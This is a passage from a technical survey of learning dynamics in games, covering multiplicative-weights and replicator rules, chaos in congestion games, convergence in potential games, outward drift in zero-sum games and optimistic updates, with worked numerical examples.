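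Averages can remain predictable even when chaos makes it impossible to predict the state in a distant round. After T rounds of the exponential rule in the congestion game, the log-odds of A equal their starting value plus η times (Tp minus the sum of the shares in those rounds). The log-odds stay bounded because the rule pushes the share back toward p whenever it is far away. Dividing by T then shows that the time average of x tends to p, whether play is settled, cyclic or chaotic.

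The long-run average of x is p, but the average payoff can stay below its equilibrium value. With γ_A + γ_B = 1, the population earns x(1 − x) on average in a round. Either fixed action would have earned p(1 − p) on average over the long run, since payoffs are linear in x. The regret per round is the long-run difference between the two, which equals the average of (x − p)², so regret is positive if play keeps fluctuating around equilibrium.

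Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*, study such averages using natural invariant measures, a tool from dynamical systems theory. A natural invariant measure is, roughly, a long-run histogram of the states visited that is the same for a large set of starting points. The histogram is enough to calculate the average of any continuous function of the state, including regret and total travel cost, without following an individual path.

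Their results also limit what Li–Yorke chaos implies about typical play. If p is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and η is large enough, play from almost every starting point converges to a cycle of n states. The chaotic set still exists, but it can have zero length, so a simulation would practically never hit it. In the example with p = 0.4 and η = 40, the starting point 0.3 passes the test for chaos, but play settles into a cycle of five states because 0.4 is 2/5. The shares are approximately 0.963, 0, 0.037, 1 and 0, which average 0.4. The population earns 0.014 a round, compared with 0.24 at equilibrium.

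Other step sizes give less orderly behaviour. At η = 26 and p = 0.3868, Bielawski and colleagues found two cycles, one of four states and one of six, so the starting share determines which appears. Near η = 31.05 and p = 0.3749, numerical evidence indicates a single histogram of shares spread over whole intervals, with no attracting cycle. Such play looks random indefinitely, although the rule is deterministic. In all these cases the shares average p, as they do at equilibrium, so an observer must also look at how much they vary to tell the difference.

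### Why the linear rule converges in potential games

The linear rule also behaves well with more than two actions. A potential game has a single function Φ of all players' strategies such that, when any player changes strategy alone, that player's payoff changes by exactly as much as Φ. Every congestion game is a potential game, and so is every coordination game in which all players earn the same payoff.

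Players who take turns to improve their payoffs raise Φ at every move, so they cannot cycle. Players who move simultaneously can lower it. In the two-road game, the potential written as a cost is 1 if the players use different roads and 1.5 if they share one. If both players take the first road with probability 0.4, the expected potential cost is 1.260. Two exponential learners with η = 10 raise it to 1.271 in one round and 1.290 in the next. Either player would have lowered it by moving alone, but both move the same way and overshoot.

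Palaiopanos and colleagues proved that, in every congestion game, the linear rule lowers this expected cost in every round until the rule reaches a rest point, with any number of players and a possibly different η for each. Their proof uses an inequality that Leonard Baum and J. A. Eagon published in the 1960s, which also explains why Baum–Welch, a standard algorithm for fitting statistical models of hidden states, keeps improving the fit. The inequality applies to any polynomial P with nonnegative coefficients whose variables are the probabilities in one or more mixed strategies. If each probability is multiplied by the derivative of P with respect to it, and each strategy is then rescaled to sum to one, P increases unless the step changes nothing.

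The linear rule is an update of this kind. In cost form, it multiplies the probability of an action by 1 − η × cost, which is proportional to 1/η − cost. Palaiopanos and colleagues construct a polynomial that equals a constant minus the expected potential cost and whose derivatives are these multipliers. Its coefficients are nonnegative if every multiplier is positive for every combination of actions, and this condition is the only limit on the step size.

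The same argument explains why the linear rule tolerates any η when payoffs are positive. If each payoff u is a constant K minus a cost, then 1 + ηu is proportional to 1 − η′ × cost, where η′ = η/(1 + ηK). For any η, η′ stays below 1/K, so the multipliers stay positive. The exponential rule has no such bound. Its multiplier is also not the derivative of a suitable polynomial, so the inequality does not apply.

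The simplest case is the proportional rule in a common-payoff game with positive payoffs. Here the polynomial is the expected payoff, which therefore rises every round even though all players update at once. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, simultaneous updates lower the average payoff.

A steadily rising potential does not by itself guarantee that play settles at one point. If a game has a line of rest points, play could drift along it forever in ever smaller steps. In *Dynamics of Games and Genes* (1983), Viktor Losert and Ethan Akin ruled this out for a class of discrete evolutionary dynamics. Mehta and colleagues credit them with the first proof that each path in such dynamics has a single limit. Palaiopanos and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the rest points are isolated, and show that play then converges to a Nash equilibrium from any start that gives every action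 positive probability.

Building on Losert and Akin, Mehta and colleagues showed which equilibria the proportional rule reaches in two-player coordination games. If the entries within each row and each column of the payoff table all differ, almost every starting point leads to a pure equilibrium. This is true even for games with infinitely many mixed equilibria, such as the game with rows (1, 4), (4, 1) and (2, 3), where all three rows earn 2.5 against an even mix of columns. They compare a mixed equilibrium to a coin standing on its edge, which falls at the slightest disturbance. In their biological reading, where the players are genes, selection alone eventually removes genetic variety in organisms with one copy of each gene, so something else, such as mutation, has to maintain it.

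### How long convergence can take

The exponential rule also never lowers the potential if its steps are small enough. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) proves this for step sizes η up to 1/L, where L measures how sharply payoffs respond to changes in the players' strategies. The result covers all learners that maximise total payoff minus a penalty. If players update one at a time instead of simultaneously, it holds at every step size.

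Reaching an equilibrium can take extremely long even when the potential keeps rising. Anagnostides and colleagues construct two-player games with m actions per player and a common payoff, in which the number of rounds required grows at least as fast as 2^(c·m log m) for some constant c > 0. The payoffs 3, 4, 5, …, 2m − 1 lie along a spiral in the payoff table. From each point on the spiral, exactly one player can gain by switching, and the switch raises the payoff by 1. The players start at the lowest of these payoffs and must pass through all the others.

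Each stage takes much longer than the one before because the players respond to total payoffs. While they earn k per round, the actions they will need later earn little, so those actions fall behind by roughly k per round. When the players need to switch to one of them, it gains only about 1 per round on the current action. A deficit that built up over 1,000 rounds at 10 per round therefore takes about 10,000 rounds to close. This repeats over about 2m stages, with the rate rising each time, so the time grows like a factorial.

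The bound holds for a fixed η and for steps that shrink like 1/t^α with α < 1. It covers the exponential rule but not the linear rule. Still, every discrete replicator rule accumulates ln f(u), so an action that has done badly for a long time recovers slowly under any f. Anagnostides and colleagues note that gradient descent finds approximate equilibria of potential games efficiently because it responds to current payoffs and does not build up a deficit from past ones.

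They also prove that if players take turns, use any no-regret rule, and change strategy only when they would gain at least ε, the players reach an approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds at most exponential in 1/ε². Fictitious play, the limit of the exponential rule for very large η, can be even slower. With n players who have two actions each, it can take a number of rounds doubly exponential in n. The construction again puts the equilibrium at the end of a long path, this time along the edges of an n-dimensional cube. These games are designed to make learning slow, so the lower bounds don't show how long it takes in typical games.

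### Learning from the moves that players actually make

All the results so far assume that players respond to each other's mixed strategies. In *Games played by Exponential Weights Algorithms*, D'Andrea, Gensbittel and Renault (2024) study players who see only the actions the others took. Each player draws an action at random, computes what each of their own actions would have earned against the others' actions, and applies the exponential rule with a fixed η. The players' strategies therefore follow a random path.

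D'Andrea and colleagues prove that in every finite game, for any choice of step sizes, either the players play a given strict equilibrium in every round from some point on, or the probability that they play it tends to zero.

In a small coordination game, both players can end up playing the same action in every round. Both earn 1 if they match and 0 otherwise, start with equal probabilities on their two actions, and use η = 1. If both choose the first action in each of the first t rounds, each plays it again with probability 1/(1 + exp(−t)). Multiplying these probabilities over all rounds and both players gives about a 9% chance that they always play the first action. The chance is the same for the second action. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that play converges to a strict equilibrium with probability one in games like this one, where players earn a positive payoff when they all choose the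 same action and 0 otherwise.

Mixed equilibria are much harder to sustain. At an ordinary mixed equilibrium, the actions a player uses earn the same on average. D'Andrea and colleagues prove that random play can converge to a mixture only if those actions earn the same against every move the opponents might make. Sooner or later, the opponents will make the same move many times in a row by chance. If two of the player's actions earn different payoffs against that move, the run multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by a large factor and moves the strategy away from the mixture. Most games have no mixture that meets the condition, so play in them can converge only to a strict equilibrium, if it converges at all.

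This result implies that two players who learn from actual moves eventually leave the mixed equilibrium of the congestion game, and a smaller step only delays their departure. This agrees with the earlier simulations of the hawk–dove game, in which one of two sampled exponential learners always ended up playing hawk and the other dove.

Play can also fail to converge when suitable equilibria exist. Suppose player 1 always earns 1, and player 2 wants to match player 1's action. If player 1 starts with equal probabilities on both actions, those probabilities never change. Player 2's log-odds then rise or fall by η with equal probability each round, and this random walk never settles.

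Small steps make the outcome of random play more predictable when the target is a strict equilibrium. Hirota simulated players who responded to sampled moves, with 4,000 runs at each step size from the starting point in the rock-paper-scissors example. Within the time limit, 94.5% of runs came close to the coordination equilibrium with η = 1, 98.3% with η = 0.5, 99.9% with η = 0.2 and 100% with η of 0.1 or less. Hirota also shows that, from a certified starting point, the probability of missing the equilibrium falls exponentially as 1/η grows.

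## Cycling in zero-sum games

Players in a coordination game can settle at a strict equilibrium, but matching pennies, a zero-sum game, has none. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if their coins match and loses 1 if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both players play heads with probability 1/2.

Let x and y be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 play heads. Player 1 earns 2(2y − 1) more from heads than from tails, and player 2 earns 2(2x − 1) less. If both favour heads, player 1 plays heads more often and player 2 shifts towards tails. Once player 2 favours tails, player 1 shifts towards tails too. Player 2 then shifts back towards heads, and the cycle repeats.

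### The distance that the replicator equation conserves

Whether the chase closes in on the equilibrium depends on the learning rule. A convenient measure of distance is the relative entropy from a player's equilibrium strategy x* to the current strategy x,

Σ x*_i ln(x*_i / x_i)

Let D be the sum of this quantity over both players. D is zero only at the equilibrium, and it grows without limit if the probability of any action played with positive probability at equilibrium tends to zero.

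Under the replicator equation, ln x_i changes at the rate u_i − ū, so player 1's part of D changes at the rate ū − Σ x*_i u_i. This is player 1's payoff minus what x* would earn against player 2's current strategy. At an interior equilibrium, x* makes all of player 2's actions equally good, so x* earns the same amount v whatever player 2 does. Player 1's part of D therefore changes at the rate ū − v. Player 2 earns −ū and would earn −v by playing its equilibrium strategy, so its part changes at the rate v − ū. The two rates cancel, so D stays constant.

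In matching pennies, D equals −½ ln(4x(1 − x)) − ½ ln(4y(1 − y)), which is 0.0408 at x = y = 0.6. Under the replicator equation, players who start there stay on the closed curve D = 0.0408, and each player's probability of heads swings between 0.36 and 0.64 forever.

With more actions, the path may not be a closed curve, but it is Poincaré recurrent, which means that from almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began infinitely often. Because D is constant, every probability also stays above a fixed positive level. Cheung (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games*, credits these results to earlier work and asks whether they also hold for the exponential rule.

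### Discrete steps move outward

It does not. Under the exponential rule, ln x_i changes by ηu_i minus the logarithm of Σ x_j exp(ηu_j). As in the regret proof, this logarithm equals ηū plus a remainder ψ, the logarithm of Σ x_j exp(η(u_j − ū)). Player 1's part of D therefore changes by η(ū − v) + ψ₁ and player 2's by η(v − ū) + ψ₂. The first terms cancel again, which leaves

new D − D = ψ₁ + ψ₂ ≈ (η²/2) × (variance of player 1's payoffs + variance of player 2's payoffs)

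The variances are taken under the current strategies. The approximation requires small steps, but because the exponential function is convex, each ψ is positive at every step size unless all of that player's actions earn the same payoff. If both ψ terms are zero, the players are already at an equilibrium. From any other interior start, D rises in every round, however small η is.

At x = y = 0.6, player 1 earns 0.2 from heads and −0.2 from tails, and player 2 earns the reverse. With η = 0.5, one round changes x to about 0.647 and y to about 0.551, and raises D from 0.0408 to 0.0504. Each player's payoff variance is 0.0384, so the formula gives an increase of 0.125 × 0.0768 = 0.0096, which matches the actual increase.

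Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, D grows by a factor of about 1 + η² per round. A smaller step size η therefore slows the move away from equilibrium but does not prevent it. With η = 0.01, D takes about 6,900 rounds to double.

The linear rule also moves outward here. Write g = 2y − 1 and h = 2x − 1 for the players' leanings towards heads. For η below 1, one round changes D by

ln(1 − η²g²h²) − ½ ln(1 − η²g²) − ½ ln(1 − η²h²)

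Since g and h lie between −1 and 1, g²h² is at most the smaller of g² and h², so the change is positive unless g and h are both zero. With the same starting point and η = 0.5, the new probabilities match those of the exponential rule to three decimal places, and D rises to 0.0505.

In matching pennies, play moves away from the equilibrium under every smooth reweighting function f with a positive slope at zero, not just the exponential. Payoffs near the equilibrium are close to zero, so any such f acts there like an exponential rule with step size f′(0)/f(0). In the congestion game, by contrast, the linear rule converged at step sizes where the exponential rule cycled.

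### Drift to the boundary

D rises every round, and Cheung proves that it grows without bound. If D stayed bounded, play would remain in a region that excludes both the equilibrium and the boundary, where some probability is zero. The payoff variances have a positive minimum in such a region, so D would rise by at least a fixed amount per round and eventually pass any bound. Therefore, for every δ > 0, at least one probability is always below δ from some round on. The proof covers step sizes up to 1/4 with payoffs between −1 and 1, and networks of players in which each linked pair plays a constant-sum game.

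Bailey and Piliouras independently used the same distance in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018) to prove that play moves away from an interior equilibrium. According to Cheung, their result also allows the step size to fall slowly and covers other learners that maximise total payoff minus a penalty. If the penalty permits probabilities of exactly zero, as in projection, play comes arbitrarily close to the boundary infinitely often but need not stay near it. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that strategies still diverge from equilibrium when players respond to each other's sampled moves.

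The set of actions with tiny probabilities keeps changing. If one action became permanently rare, the players would in effect be playing the game without it, and the game's value to the player who lost that action would be lower. But a player's long-run average payoff must stay within about 2.1η of the value of the full game, so for small η the action has to come back. Cheung proves that at least two probabilities fall below every positive level infinitely often and also return above a fixed level infinitely often. In matching pennies, losing an action lowers the game's value to that player by 1 per round, and the result holds for η below 1/7 with a return level of 1/7.

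### Why the averages can still converge

Outward drift sounds incompatible with the guarantee that average play approaches equilibrium, but the two are linked by an exact formula. Adding up the changes in ln x_k over T rounds gives, for player 1's best action k in hindsight,

η × regret = ln(x_k(T) / x_k(0)) + sum of ψ₁ over all rounds

The same holds for player 2, and the two players' ψ terms add up to the total rise in D. The logarithms cannot exceed a constant that depends on the starting strategies, so the players' combined regret is the rise in D divided by η, plus a bounded amount. Dividing this regret by T gives the gap that measures how far average play is from equilibrium, so average play converges to equilibrium if D grows more slowly than T.

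In matching pennies, the earlier regret bound limits the rise in D to η² per round, which keeps the long-run gap at or below η, but D actually rises much more slowly. When both players are nearly certain of their actions, the payoff variances are tiny and D hardly changes. It rises mainly while one player passes through an even mixture. Circuits farther from equilibrium take longer because log-odds change by at most 2η per round. D therefore grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds T, and the gap shrinks roughly as 1/√T.

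In the example with η = 0.5, the players complete about one circuit in 15 rounds. By then their probabilities of heads are about 0.85 and 0.81, and D is 0.59. Their average probabilities over those rounds are 0.465 and 0.545, which give a gap of 0.16.

Cheung also derives a lower bound on regret from the drift. Once one probability has fallen to half its starting value, another must have risen, and by the formula, that rise implies regret. If players start from equal probabilities on n actions and this is not an equilibrium, then in every sufficiently late round T some player, possibly a different one each round, has regret per round of at least 1/(4η(n − 1)T). The bound allows the averages to converge, but not faster than 1/T. Cheung could not prove a larger bound, because play might approach a state in which the payoff variances vanish.

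### Rock-paper-scissors in one population

In a single population playing rock-paper-scissors, the choice of f can decide whether play moves inward or outward. Let the payoffs be b for a win, a for a tie and c for a loss, with b > a > c. The equal mix is an equilibrium, and the boundary contains a cycle in which the whole population plays rock, then paper, then scissors, then rock again.

Consider a population that is almost all rock, with very few paper players. Rock earns a, paper b and scissors c. Paper gains on rock by ln f(b) − ln f(a) per round in logarithms, while scissors loses ln f(a) − ln f(c). By the time paper takes over, the logarithm of the rarest share has changed by the factor

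r = (ln f(a) − ln f(c)) / (ln f(b) − ln f(a))

relative to its size at the start of the rock phase. If r is above 1, the rarest action is rarer at each turn, and the boundary cycle attracts nearby states. This happens when ln f(a) exceeds the mean of ln f(b) and ln f(c), the stability condition that Viossat gives for discrete time. For the replicator equation, the condition is that a exceeds the mean of b and c.

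In the earlier game with T, M and B, the payoffs are b = 4, a = 2.3 and c = 1. The tie payoff a is below 2.5, the mean of b and c, so the boundary repels play under the replicator equation and under the exponential rule at every η. Under the proportional rule, r is 1.5 and the boundary attracts play. Each phase lasts about 1.5 times as long as the one before. When a phase ends, it makes up about a third of all rounds so far, so the average shares never settle either.

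Discrete steps overshoot near the equal mix, as they do in matching pennies, so the equal mix attracts nearby states only if the slope of ln f at the average payoff of 2.43 is below 0.177.

| Rule | Boundary cycle | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator equation | Repels | Attracts |
| Exponential rule, η = 0.1 | Repels | Attracts |
| Exponential rule, η = 0.5 | Repels | Repels |
| Linear rule, C = 10 | Repels | Attracts |
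| Proportional rule | Attracts | Repels |

With η = 0.5, the population under the exponential rule keeps circling between the equal mix and the boundary. The linear rule has no such middle case because both of its conditions change at the same background fitness, C = 3.2, which is also the value at which M stopped surviving in the earlier game.

In the zero-sum version, the payoffs for a win, a tie and a loss are 1, 0 and −1. The tie payoff is the mean of the other two, and solutions of the replicator equation cycle. The linear rule moves outward at every permitted step size because its logarithm is concave. The exponential rule meets the boundary condition with equality, but the argument about D also applies to one population, so it too drifts outward.

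### Optimistic multiplicative weights

The outward push comes from responding to payoffs that are already out of date when the players move. Suppose instead that each player could respond to the next round's payoffs:

new x_i ∝ x_i exp(η × next u_i)

Going from the new strategies back to the old ones, the implicit step is an ordinary exponential step with the sign of every payoff reversed. The reversed game is still zero-sum and has the same interior equilibrium, so the backward step raises the distance D and the forward step lowers it. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) compare the three cases in *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games*. D stays constant in continuous time, rises under ordinary steps and falls under implicit steps.

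No player can carry out the implicit step, because the next payoffs depend on the opponent's next move. Optimistic multiplicative weights estimates the next payoffs by assuming that the latest change in payoffs will repeat, so it replaces u_i with u_i + (u_i − u_i′), where u_i′ is the previous payoff. The next table gives D in matching pennies from x = y = 0.6 with η = 0.5. The first optimistic step is an ordinary step because there is no earlier payoff.

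| Rounds | Replicator equation | Exponential rule | Optimistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 | 0.0408 |
| 1 | 0.0408 | 0.0504 | 0.0504 |
| 5 | 0.0408 | 0.115 | 0.0230 |
| 10 | 0.0408 | 0.289 | 0.0026 |
| 15 | 0.0408 | 0.585 | 0.0002 |

Daskalakis and Panageas (2018) proved in *Last-Iterate Convergence* that the current strategies converge under the optimistic rule in zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium. They were interested partly in training generative adversarial networks, where two neural networks compete in a similar game.

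Convergence still depends on the step size. In *Stability and Convergence of Optimistic Exponential Weights with Asymmetric Step Sizes*, Hadiji and Sachs (2026) let the two players use different step sizes and found that these affect the stability of an interior equilibrium only through their product. If the product times the square of the largest payoff is at most 1/6, play converges from every interior start, provided that the rule has finitely many rest points. In matching pennies, the exact threshold for stability near the equilibrium is 1/3, so players with equal step sizes can use values up to about 0.577. The step size of 0.5 in the table gives a product of 0.25, which is between the two thresholds, so play that starts near the equilibrium converges but the proof of global convergence does not apply.

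Hadiji and Sachs also vary the weight m on the correction, so that the learner uses u_i + m(u_i − u_i′). If m is one half or less, the correction is too weak to outweigh the outward push, and interior equilibria of zero-sum games are unstable at every step size.

### How slow the optimistic rule can be

When the equilibrium is unique and interior, D eventually shrinks by a roughly constant factor per round. Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026) proved in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?* how this factor depends on δ, the smallest probability in the equilibrium. The number of rounds needed can grow exponentially in 1/δ, and they show that this dependence cannot be improved.

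Convergence can be slow because the rule reduces D by an amount that depends on the payoff variances, which are tiny near the boundary. If the equilibrium is close to the boundary, play spends much of its time there. For example, if both players' equilibrium strategies are (0.9, 0.1) and both start at (0.5, 0.5), the probability of the rarer action falls as low as 0.000025 on the curve of constant D through the start. If the equilibrium strategies are (0.5, 0.5) and both players start at (0.25, 0.75), the lowest probability on the curve is 0.17. Lazarsfeld and colleagues simulated both games with η = 0.2 and found much slower convergence in the first.

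*From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports a 2024 proof by Cai and colleagues that the current strategy under the optimistic rule can converge arbitrarily slowly. For any number of rounds T, there is a game with two actions per player in which the players are still a fixed distance from equilibrium after T rounds, so no convergence rate for the current strategy can hold across all games. The rule's time averages, however, approach equilibrium at a rate of 1/T in every zero-sum game.

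For two-action games, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove the weaker guarantee that in at least one of the first T rounds, the players could gain at most order 1/√T by deviating, up to logarithmic factors. The previous bound was of order T^(−1/6). The strategies in that round may still be far from the equilibrium in relative entropy, and the same paper proves that no uniform rate exists for that distance. This is possible because a player can lose very little by using an action with the wrong probability if that action is almost never used at equilibrium.

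### Conflict and common interest in one game

Cycling also occurs outside zero-sum games, and harmonic games are another opposite of potential games. *A Geometric Decomposition of Finite Games* (Legacci, Mertikopoulos and Pradelski, 2024) builds on a known result that every finite game is the sum of a potential game and a harmonic game. In a harmonic game, the gains and losses from all possible deviations by single players add up to zero at every combination of pure actions. In matching pennies, when both play heads, player 1 would lose 2 by switching and player 2 would gain 2.

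Under the replicator equation, play in a potential game converges. Legacci and colleagues prove that every harmonic game has a conserved quantity like D and that its play is Poincaré recurrent. Their result holds for any number of players, and the payoffs need not sum to zero. They measure distances between strategies so that, under the replicator equation, each player follows the steepest ascent of their own payoff. With distances measured this way, the equation preserves volume exactly when the game is harmonic, and a flow that preserves volume cannot draw all nearby states into one point.

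Although the decomposition splits a game's payoffs into parts, the paths of the whole game need not be a blend of the paths of those parts. Suppose player 1 earns 3 for a match and −3 for a mismatch, while player 2 earns −1 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. This game is the sum of a common-payoff game with stakes of 1 and matching pennies with stakes of 2. Play still circles forever, because one third of player 1's relative entropy plus all of player 2's stays constant. If the common stakes rise above 2, both players want to match, and play converges to a match from almost every start. A more general definition of harmonic games, which gives each player a weight, also includes the game in which play circles.

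Lazarsfeld and colleagues later extended the results on speed to this broader class. Under a mild condition on the game, they prove that the optimistic rule converges to an equilibrium at a geometric rate in harmonic games with any number of players, provided the steps are very small. If there are many equilibria, the starting point determines which one the rule reaches. For harmonic games in which payoffs come from pairwise interactions, they also prove that the ordinary rule moves away from the equilibrium at a geometric rate within any fixed region, which matches the factor of 1 + η² in matching pennies.

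*Last-iterate Convergence for Symmetric, General-sum, 2 × 2 Games* (Wang, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) proves that the current strategies of the ordinary exponential rule converge to a Nash equilibrium from every non-degenerate start in symmetric two-action games, where both players face the same payoff matrix. Some cases need a limit on η, which is 4 for the hawk–dove game. The result does not cover matching pennies, which is not symmetric because one player wants to match and the other does not.

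### Cycles that attract

In matching pennies, the replicator equation's closed curves neither attract nor repel nearby play, so small changes to the rule can turn them into outward or inward spirals. Other games have cycles that attract nearby play. An attractor of the replicator equation survives small changes to the rule, so exponential learners with small enough steps also end up near it.

Shapley's three-action game is the classic example. Its only equilibrium is interior and unstable, and play approaches a cycle through six combinations of pure actions. James Jordan found a similar cycle in a game with three players and two actions each. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, explain both cases with the game's preference graph. This graph has a node for each combination of pure actions and an arrow wherever a single player would do at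 least as well by switching. If a cycle in the graph has no arrows leading out of it, it is an attractor of the replicator equation, whatever the exact payoffs. For other cycles, they give a polynomial-time test for stability, and they prove that a cycle is stable under the replicator equation exactly when it is stable under best-reply dynamics.

The length of the cycle affects whether average play converges. In matching pennies, play cycles through four strategy combinations, and average play converges to equilibrium. Biggar and Papadimitriou cite a result by Vijay Krishna and Tomas Sjöström that, in a two-player game with an interior equilibrium, the averages of fictitious play do not converge if play follows a cycle of more than four combinations.

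*What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) examines how far the graph of players' preferences between pure strategy combinations determines the attractors of the replicator equation and other learning rules that maximise total payoff minus a penalty. No arrow in the graph can lead from a pure combination inside an attractor to one outside it. If every combination can be reached from every other by following arrows, as in matching pennies, the only attractor is the whole strategy space.

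A set of pure combinations can have no arrows leading out and still be unstable. Abbadi and colleagues construct such a set in a game with three players and two actions each, where play that starts close to the mixtures of those combinations drifts away. Each deviation from the set is unprofitable at a pure combination, but the sizes of the payoffs determine whether the losses outweigh the gains as play moves around inside the set. Abbadi and colleagues also give a condition on the payoffs that guarantees stability, and it holds for the six-step cycle in Jordan's game.
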